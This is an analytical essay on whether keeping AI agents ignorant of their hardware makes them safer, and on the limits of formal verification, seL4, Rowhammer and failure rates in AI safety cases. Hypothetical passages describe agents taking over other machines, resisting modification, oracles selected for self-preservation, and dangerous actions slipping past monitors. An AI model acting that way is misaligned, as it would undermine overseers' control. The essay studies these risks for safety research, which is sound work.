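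In a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), an essay on what dualistic agents fail to understand, Adele_L suggested that an agent might be safer if it knew nothing of its hardware. Suppose a dualistic agent wants more computing power and finds a large computer it can easily access. It begins to reprogram that computer, which is the one it runs on, and destroys itself. Adele_L thought this might act as a fuse, stopping an AI that became too ambitious. Developers could also have such an agent design its successor, then switch the agent off and check the design before building it.

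An agent that knows nothing of its hardware may stop itself by reprogramming the machine it runs on, but nothing makes it start with that machine. A fuse, by contrast, fails before the rest of the circuit because an engineer chose the current at which it melts. If the agent runs on one of 1,000 similar machines and reprograms them in random order, it will take over about 500 others on average before it reaches its own. If it runs on 100 of the 1,000 and stops when it loses any one of them, the average is about nine.

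The general case for ignorance has five premises:

1. An agent can plan to alter or protect its machine only if its world model includes the machine.
2. Designers can keep the machine out of the model.
3. Learning will not put it back.
4. An agent without this knowledge will not do similar harm by accident or by trial and error.
5. The agent is still useful enough to be worth building.

The premise about planning is hard to dispute, since a planner can't aim at something it doesn't represent. The others are much less certain.

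### Keeping one subject out of a world model

An agent that predicts the world well tends to work out whatever its designers left out. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. Simply forbidding it to model the basement would probably lead it to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime could find out by multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such an exclusion last, but that an imperfect one might be good enough in practice.

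Computers affect so much of the world that an agent may need to know about hardware to do its job. An agent that forecasts electricity demand needs to know that data centers use power, and one that repairs servers needs to know how memory fails. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses keeping an AI from thinking about a different subject, distant superintelligences that might manipulate it. It concludes that such exclusion is possible but less practical than making the AI resistant to manipulation.

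In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed a narrower kind of ignorance for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. His oracle learns by predicting hidden parts of internet data, so its world model can include chips, supercomputers and AI projects. It lacks only the idea that it is one of these projects. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may know from the news that an AI project uses that machine, but it has no concept of "me" to connect with the project.

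To find a cure for cancer, the operators would have the oracle compute the most likely course of events in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment it described. Once newspapers reported the success, the oracle's data would include stories about the oracle. If the operators next asked about Alzheimer's disease, the oracle might predict that scientists in Mexico would get the cure from their own oracle, and would then have to predict that oracle's answer. Byrnes therefore suggests asking how people with no access to AI oracles would find the cure.

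Some readers doubted that anyone could build this. One pointed out that a system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows about its own influence, so training may produce self-knowledge without anyone intending it. Byrnes hoped to label every variable as knowledge either of the world or of the oracle's own workings, and to verify that the two never mix. But he acknowledges that the physical machine's timing can leak into the world model through race conditions, in which a result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

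Another reader had worked at a company that removed personal details from customer data. The company met the legal standard, but its staff could still narrow a record down to about three people. Computers may be just as hard to anonymize. Picking out one among ten million takes only about 23 bits of information, and the date and the type of chip supply some of them.

An agent can also have a reason to protect the machine it runs on without knowing that the machine is its own. If it wants the world to contain more paperclips and knows that an AI in Mexico is good at making them, it has a reason to keep that AI running, even if it doesn't realize that it is that AI. Byrnes's oracle avoids this problem only if it doesn't choose answers for their effects. A commenter similarly argued that a system that picks its answers by their predicted consequences is an agent whether or not its memory contains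 the sentence "I am running on this specific computer". Not knowing which machine it runs on therefore adds little to the oracle's safety, which comes mainly from how it chooses its answers.

Byrnes soon moved toward this view. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, published a few weeks later, argues that self-unawareness is unnecessary and might harm the world model, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. Developers would instead choose the training data in advance, freeze the model after training and only let it answer questions about a world without advanced AI. Byrnes argued that training adjusts the model to fit data it has already seen, so it doesn't reward attempts to make future data more predictable. Byrnes later became less confident of this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) warns that scoring oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive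 to give answers that make the world more predictable.

### Goals about a simulated world

Designers can also try to make the hardware irrelevant to what the agent wants. One approach to oracles depends on restricting an oracle's options until its domain is narrow from its own perspective. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* describes doing this, and being sure enough of it to proceed, as a central difficulty of the approach. A simulated world looks promising because its rules are complete. If an agent wants only to win at chess on an abstract board, controlling a power station doesn't change which moves win, although more computing power might help it find them.

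Stuart Armstrong, in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, puts an AI inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose rules the AI knows. Its utility, u, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on events in the simulation. It considers two hypotheses: H1, that the rules always hold, and H2, that random bits sometimes flip. It also has a button that shuts down the simulation and itself. Let T be the time at which it presses the button, r its discount factor, and q the probability it gives H2. Its expected score is then

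r^T × ((1 − q)u + 2q)

Waiting reduces the score slightly at each step, so the agent should wait only while it can raise u enough to offset the loss. Under H2 it gets 2 whatever it achieves, so it should press the button at once. Suppose r is 0.99, u is 0.5, and one more step would add 0.01 to u. The agent continues if q is below about 20% and shuts down if q is higher. Bits can flip at random only if something outside the simulation interferes, so the agent treats signs of the real world as a reason to stop.

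This agent still knows something about hardware, because H2 is a simple model of hardware errors. It knows that the abstract machine can fail, but not what causes the failures or how to use them. Ordinary faults could interrupt it often. At the average rate in large fleets, a group of 1,000 processors makes a silent error about every seven weeks, and any error that the agent noticed might shut it down.

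The agent could also learn more from experience than its designers intended. V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's essay, expects a smart enough agent to include itself in its world model if that helps explain what it observes. V_V notes that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and injuries change how they think.

Whether an agent in a simulation stays ignorant of its hardware depends on the pattern of hardware errors. Suppose "my world runs on a physical computer" takes 1,000 bits more to describe than "bits flip at random". A Solomonoff-style learner would then start by giving it 2^−1000 times the weight of the random hypothesis. Truly random flips would never make up the difference. But real defects tend to recur with particular data and at particular temperatures. If the physical hypothesis narrows down where and when each flip happens by a factor of a million,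 each flip adds about 20 bits of support, and 50 flips make the two hypotheses equally likely. Good error correction would therefore help keep the agent ignorant.

Designers could permanently rule out the physical hypothesis by giving it a probability of zero. This is possible for a learner with an explicit list of hypotheses, but a neural network has no such list to edit. Bensinger accepts that an AI may need a narrower range of hypotheses than a person, because people have to check its prior before using it. The examples in that discussion are exotic, such as uncomputable physics, whereas hardware will eventually affect any AI on a real computer.

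Knowing a little about the hardware can be worse than knowing nothing. Armstrong first considered an agent that knows it is machine A and looks for the best action that machine A can compute. It would not modify itself, because an action computed after the change would no longer be machine A's. Armstrong abandoned the idea because the agent would also try to stop people from modifying it, which gives it a goal in the physical world.

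An agent that cares only about a simulation can still produce dangerous designs. Armstrong imagines asking for a cure for flu and getting a virus that makes people immune, then kills them a few years later. The agent isn't trying to hurt anyone outside the simulation, but people who used its design would die. Armstrong recommends checking whether a solution achieves its goal in any unintended way. This check is easier if the simulation is unlike the real world, but the agent's designs are then likely to be less useful. Some tasks need only a narrow simulation, though. For example, the agent could list molecules likely to bind to a protein, and chemists could test the top 1,000.

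### Harm without foresight

An agent that doesn't know about a danger may cause it by accident. The anvil problem is one example. Another is an agent that lowers its own supply voltage because its model omits the faults this can cause. Circuits that limit voltage and temperature can prevent some accidents even if the agent doesn't understand the danger. An agent that manages a data center needs many more of these limits than an oracle that only outputs text.

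An agent can exploit its hardware by trial and error without knowing anything about it, as evolution strategies did when they exploited rounding. Byrnes describes a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. A learner with access to the timing would use the difference to predict hidden bits. Byrnes expects ordinary security methods to fix such leaks. In discussing the self-unaware oracle, Byrnes contrasts bacteria, which can only repeat what has worked, with people, who can choose an effective action the first time because they foresee its results. Byrnes thinks only foresight about the real world makes an AI unusually dangerous.

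A commenter disagrees, recalling a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer had too little, even though it had no information about them. The commenter also mentions evolution, which has no foresight yet produced humans.

Selection can also act on whole projects, as another commenter suggests. Suppose 10% of oracles happen to give answers that encourage people to keep them running, and this lowers their chance of being shut down each year from 40% to 20%. After five years, they will make up 32% of the remaining oracles, although none of them planned to survive.

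Ignorance helps mainly against harms that take several steps with no reward along the way, which blind search almost never finds.

### A first stage or a foundation

Bensinger was "not sure" that dualism, or "Cartesianism," was "the right sort of corner to cut," even temporarily. A dualistic agent can't reason well about changes to itself, so programmers would have to do most of the work of improving it. Its errors are also hard to predict. For example, it might tamper with its camera, believing that this changed the world itself. Bensinger thought that by the time researchers had corrected all such errors, they might have been able to build an agent that understood its place in the world.

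In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected that AIXI and Solomonoff induction would not work as a "conceptual foundation" for the kind of AI he wanted. Such an AI would need to modify itself stably, which requires a model of how it works and of what each change would do.

Defenders can answer that a limited agent doesn't have to be the foundation for stronger ones. Byrnes wanted the oracle to help people invent technology and design a safe agent, after which they would rely on other methods. The oracle could suggest improvements to its own design if people described that design to it in the third person. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky as long as people check the new design and don't simply extend the old one. Bensinger's concern that the limited agent might take as long to build as a better one remains.

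Competition is a further difficulty. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that AIs limited to computation will be less intelligent and less valuable than AIs that act on their own. A commenter on Byrnes's proposal expected that somebody would soon turn a powerful world model into an agent. Byrnes replied that some people will always want to try unsafe designs, so any approach must eventually be replaced. In 2022, Byrnes added a note to a related essay, *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, saying that the essay was old, partly mistaken and no longer representative of Byrnes's thinking.

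### What language models already know

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's language-model agents as text predictors that developers adapted for control by adding tools and other software. It calls this arrangement "Cartesian agency". The boundary between the model and the software makes tools and oversight easier to add but creates a bottleneck between prediction and control.

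These agents are dualistic in structure, with a fixed interface to the world, but they still know a great deal about the hardware and software behind it. Their training text describes chips, memory errors and language models, and developers usually tell them that they are AI models. The best of them write chip code that runs faster than code by human experts, and one has supervised a training run and dealt with hardware failures. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which Byrnes considered incompatible with self-unawareness.

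Filtering the training text would have to be extremely thorough. If ten million passages describe how memory chips fail and a filter catches 99.9% of them, 10,000 remain. A model could also use text about physics, electronics and programming to infer some of what the filter removed. And a filter good enough to work would remove much of what agents need to write chip code or repair servers.

Operators can withhold facts about a particular machine, such as its temperature, voltage and error log, more easily than they can withhold general knowledge of chips. They can also deny the agent control over the machine's settings. An agent that understands chips in general then has less to plan with, and operators can check its permissions much more easily than they can check what a neural network knows. But an agent that can't see the voltage log can't use it to decide when to recheck a proof, so someone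 else has to watch the log and order the check.

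## Safety arguments that assume the hardware runs the program as written

Whatever an agent knows about its hardware, the people who deploy it may have to argue that it is safe. The strongest evidence they could offer is a mathematical proof about the agent's program. Such a proof has the form "if the machine behaves like this model, the program has this property". Let M mean that the machine behaves like the model, and F that the property fails. A correct proof makes P(F|M) zero, so

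P(F) = P(F|not M) × P(not M)

Even when a proof removes the doubts about a program, the machine may still fail to run it as written. Computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing in the 1980s about how much a proof is worth if it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

### Fetzer's argument

According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct. By the 1980s, such proofs were a business worth millions of dollars a year. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had called programming "an exact science" because people could in principle deduce everything a program would do from its text.

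The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs running on computers. A computer is a physical system, and we can know what it will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

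Fetzer's article provoked furious letters. One, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that he was wrong about the field's purpose, which was never to give an absolute guarantee. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes some calmer replies. Bevier, Smith and Young admitted that physical gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but thought the difference too small to matter. They regarded verification as a science that predicts very accurately what computers will do. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides, and wrote that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

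Barwise thought that many people in the dispute had confused a mathematical model with the thing it models. As in any applied mathematics, a theorem about a model of a computer applies to a real computer to the extent that the model fits. Hoare's claim was about what a program does "in any given environment", and Barwise pointed out that "environment" can mean a physical machine or a mathematical model of one. Hoare's claim can therefore be true of the model even though Fetzer's argument applies to the machine.

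Fetzer was right that no deduction can establish M, but wrong to conclude from this that there is little to gain from trying to guarantee that programs are reliable. Engineers can test M separately, and one set of tests supports the proofs of every program that runs on the same type of chip. They can also measure the gap that Bevier, Smith and Young called small. At one silent error per processor in 140 years, the gap is small enough for most programs on a single machine.

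### What the seL4 proofs assume

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced a computer-checked proof that the C code of a small kernel called seL4 always follows its specification. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written assembly code were correct. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler.

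According to the seL4 project, the proofs rule out whole classes of common mistakes, including buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and memory leaks. This is the benefit Dobson and Randell described. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining conditions, and this table shows the main ones.

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Tampering, a defect, a cosmic ray, or use outside the specified operating conditions |
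| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM) are correct | A programming mistake |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code put the kernel in a sound initial state | A programming mistake |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | A device that overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Timing |

All three kinds of hardware leak fall outside these proofs. The developers state that the proofs' predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. Rowhammer also violates the hardware assumption, because it lets a program change memory that the model assumes is protected from it. Timing leaks affect only the proof that secrets stay secret, which covers information stored in the kernel but not how long operations take.

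These assumptions are not equally credible. A sound chip behaves as the model predicts almost all the time, so someone relying on the correctness proof mainly needs an error rate. But the assumption that the model includes every channel is false, as the developers acknowledge: "We know this not to be the case." The secrecy proof is still valid for the channels in the model, but protection against timing leaks requires a separate argument.

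The kernel has also done well in practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This supports the replies to Fetzer. A conditional proof can make a physical machine much harder to attack, even though nobody has proved the condition.

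### Moving the assumption down

Engineers can replace part of the hardware assumption with another proof, for example that a processor's design follows its instruction set. The proof about the program then depends on a narrower assumption, that the finished chip matches the verified design. Engineers have verified some of the hardest parts of a chip this way. In one case, proving a design for double-precision division correct took 7.5 hours of computing.

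Whether a proof like this would have caught the Pentium's division fault depends on how the fault arose. If the designers drew the boundary of the lookup table in the wrong place, a proof about the design would have exposed the mistake. If a script dropped entries while transferring a correct table to the chip, as Intel maintained, the proof would have missed the fault unless it covered the script's output. No proof about logic alone would have caught the fault in the early 386 processors, whose logic was correct but whose electrical margins were too small.

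Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, include bit flips in the mathematical description of a programming language. A write usually turns one state of the memory into exactly one other in such descriptions, but in theirs each read or write gives a probability distribution over states, because it may also flip bits in nearby locations. Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever, and the two variables are in adjacent rows of memory. The probability that x is still 1 falls each time the loop repeats, whereas in the usual description x stays 1. A flip can also change which instructions run. If a program copies y into x and then checks whether they are equal, a flip between these steps can send it into code that should never run.

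One defense is to store important data far apart. Berger and Naseredini prove that a program then behaves exactly as it would without Rowhammer, for any number of steps, under these conditions:

- Accessing a location can flip bits only within a certain set of locations around it.
- None of the program's protected locations is in the set around another.
- The program accesses only protected locations.

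The result holds whatever the probabilities of the flips, even if every access corrupts everything within its reach. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

This replaces a false assumption, that memory changes only when a program writes to it, with a more plausible one about how far disturbances reach. Someone still has to measure that distance for each device, because manufacturers don't publish the layout of the rows and chips remap addresses internally. Tests with simpler attacks could underestimate the distance, because an attack called Half-Double combines accesses at different distances to flip bits beyond the immediately neighboring rows. The theorem also doesn't cover flips caused by cosmic rays, because in its model only reads and writes cause flips.

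Each of these proofs makes the remaining assumption narrower and easier to test, but none can remove it. seL4's developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check them by means other than proof.

### Proofs for advanced AI

To protect people from advanced AI, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof of their own safety. The hardware would check each program's proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. AI systems could find the proofs, and people wouldn't need to trust those systems, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One checker that can handle all of standard mathematics is only 300 lines of Python.

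Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantee to a law of physics, since even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. They also say that checking a proof needs only "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". But their list of unsolved problems includes much of what the guarantee requires. Researchers would have to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation, and prove that the device's sensors detect every physically possible attack in time for it to erase its cryptographic keys. Until somebody builds this "provably compliant hardware", the comparison with physical law applies only to the model of the device.

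"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" also argues that proof is the only safe option. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. But the theorem shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. A more important problem for hardware is that a property can have a valid proof and still fail on a real chip if the axioms don't fit that chip, for example because they describe memory without Rowhammer.

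*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader family of proposals. Each has a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how well the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee covers both hardware and software, and the world model must include every effect that matters for safety. Under this definition, a world model that leaves out a relevant hardware fault is wrong.

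Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give. The lowest level is having no explicit model, and the next is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Near the top is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. They note that even perfect knowledge of those laws would not be enough, because predictions also depend on initial conditions. For a chip, these include whether a particular transistor has a defect.

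The world model can be uncertain, and the guarantee then becomes weaker. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 10^−6, this is only 37% over a million steps. The verifier can't supply ε, which for hardware has to come from tests and fleet records, like the error rates in the simulation lemma.

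### The critics

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

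Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Its wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have added a backdoor. Checking would take continuous physical inspection, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all.

Most of Dickson's criticism, however, concerns biology and people. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly describes the necessary world models as far beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

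A commenter replied to Dickson that the proposals ask for much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens, or an AI chip that stops working after a set time. This is a good reply, because such guarantees require almost no biology. But a proof that a synthesizer rejects every sequence on a list is mostly about a computer and the machinery it controls, so hardware faults and tampering account for much more of the remaining doubt.

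The British government's research agency ARIA has since changed its Safeguarded AI program, which originally aimed to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann, who directs the program, considered timely international agreement less likely. AI had also advanced faster than expected, so the program moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. It now focuses first on cybersecurity, and later applications may include processors and code verified against models of the hardware.

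Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The program also treats Dickson's question of whether a proof applies to a particular machine as an open problem. So at least some of the field's supporters now agree with its critics about what the difficulty is.

### Arguments based on tests

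A developer can also present a safety argument as a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence for others to review. Current evidence about the safety of AI models comes mostly from tests. An argument based on tests on real machines assumes that the machines used later will fail no more often than the test machines did. Unlike a proof, it doesn't have to assume perfect hardware, since any fault that occurs during a test affects the result.

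Tests are also too short to reveal very rare faults. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a billion hours, 100,000 machines would have to run for nearly three and a half years without a dangerous failure.

A safety case may depend on hardware without mentioning it. Suppose it relies on a monitor that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. If the monitor and the agent share a processor, a single fault could make the agent misbehave and the monitor miss it, so a reviewer should ask where each one runs. Deliberately altering a model's stored weights can also change its trained behavior, so test results are useful only if nobody has changed the weights since the tests.

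### A hundred thousand machines for a year

Suppose a developer has proved a safety property of an agent's program, and there is no doubt at all about the proof. Each machine that runs the program has a dangerous hardware failure, one that makes the property false, at a rate of 10^−9 an hour. For a single machine, this is one failure in about 114,000 years. But 100,000 machines run for 876 million hours in a year, so the expected number of failures is

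100,000 × 8,760 × 10^−9 ≈ 0.9

If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the year is about 58%. To lower this to 1%, each machine's failure rate would have to be about 10^−11 per hour.

The rate of 10^−9 is an illustration, but a plausible one. At the average rate for large fleets, 100,000 processors make about 700 silent errors a year, so a rate of 10^−9 would mean that about one silent error in 800 is dangerous. Nearly all of the 700 would come from about 100 defective processors. If dangerous failures follow the same pattern, a test that finds 40% of the defective processors would reduce the expected number of dangerous failures from 0.9 to 0.5.

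Redundancy can reduce the risk much further. Suppose every dangerous action needs approval from two machines, so that both would have to fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, 100,000 such pairs would have about one double failure in a billion years. But if 1% of failures have a common cause that affects both machines, the pairs would have a double failure about every 114 years.

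An adversary can defeat this protection entirely. Someone who finds a repeatable way to cause the failure can use it on every machine of the same design, including the second machine in each pair. The number of failures then depends on how many machines the attacker can reach, up to 100,000. An error rate measured in normal use doesn't help estimate that number. Tegmark and Omohundro want their systems to withstand a superintelligent adversary, so they need the hardware assumption to hold in the worst case, whereas many ordinary uses of a verified program only need it to hold on average.

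### Which premise fails first

The assumption that hardware runs the program as written is rarely the weakest premise in an argument about what an AI system will do to people. If the agents on the 100,000 machines attempt a dangerous action 1,000 times a year and a monitor misses 1% of these attempts, the misses lead to ten failures a year, compared with 0.9 from the hardware. Making the hardware ten times as reliable would prevent less than one failure a year, while making the monitor ten times as reliable would prevent nine. Hardware causes more failures than the monitor only when the monitor misses fewer than about one attempt in 1,100.

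Specifications also tend to fail before hardware does. Barwise observed in 1989 that many bugs are situations and uses that a program's designers failed to anticipate, rather than errors in the program. Modeling a computer is much easier than modeling its users and surroundings, and a program that perfectly carries out the wrong algorithm is useless. An AI system that deals with the public has far more varied surroundings than the programs Barwise had in mind, and nobody has a complete formal definition of the harms it should avoid.

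When a safety property is simple and concerns the machine itself, as with a proof checker, a kernel that keeps programs apart or a switch that shuts down a chip, people can specify it exactly and need to know little about the outside world. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether the hardware works as the model predicts, especially if someone is trying to make it fail. Proposals for guaranteed safety depend on such components to enforce everything else. If the hardware lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof, a careful specification of harm will not stop the unsafe program from running.
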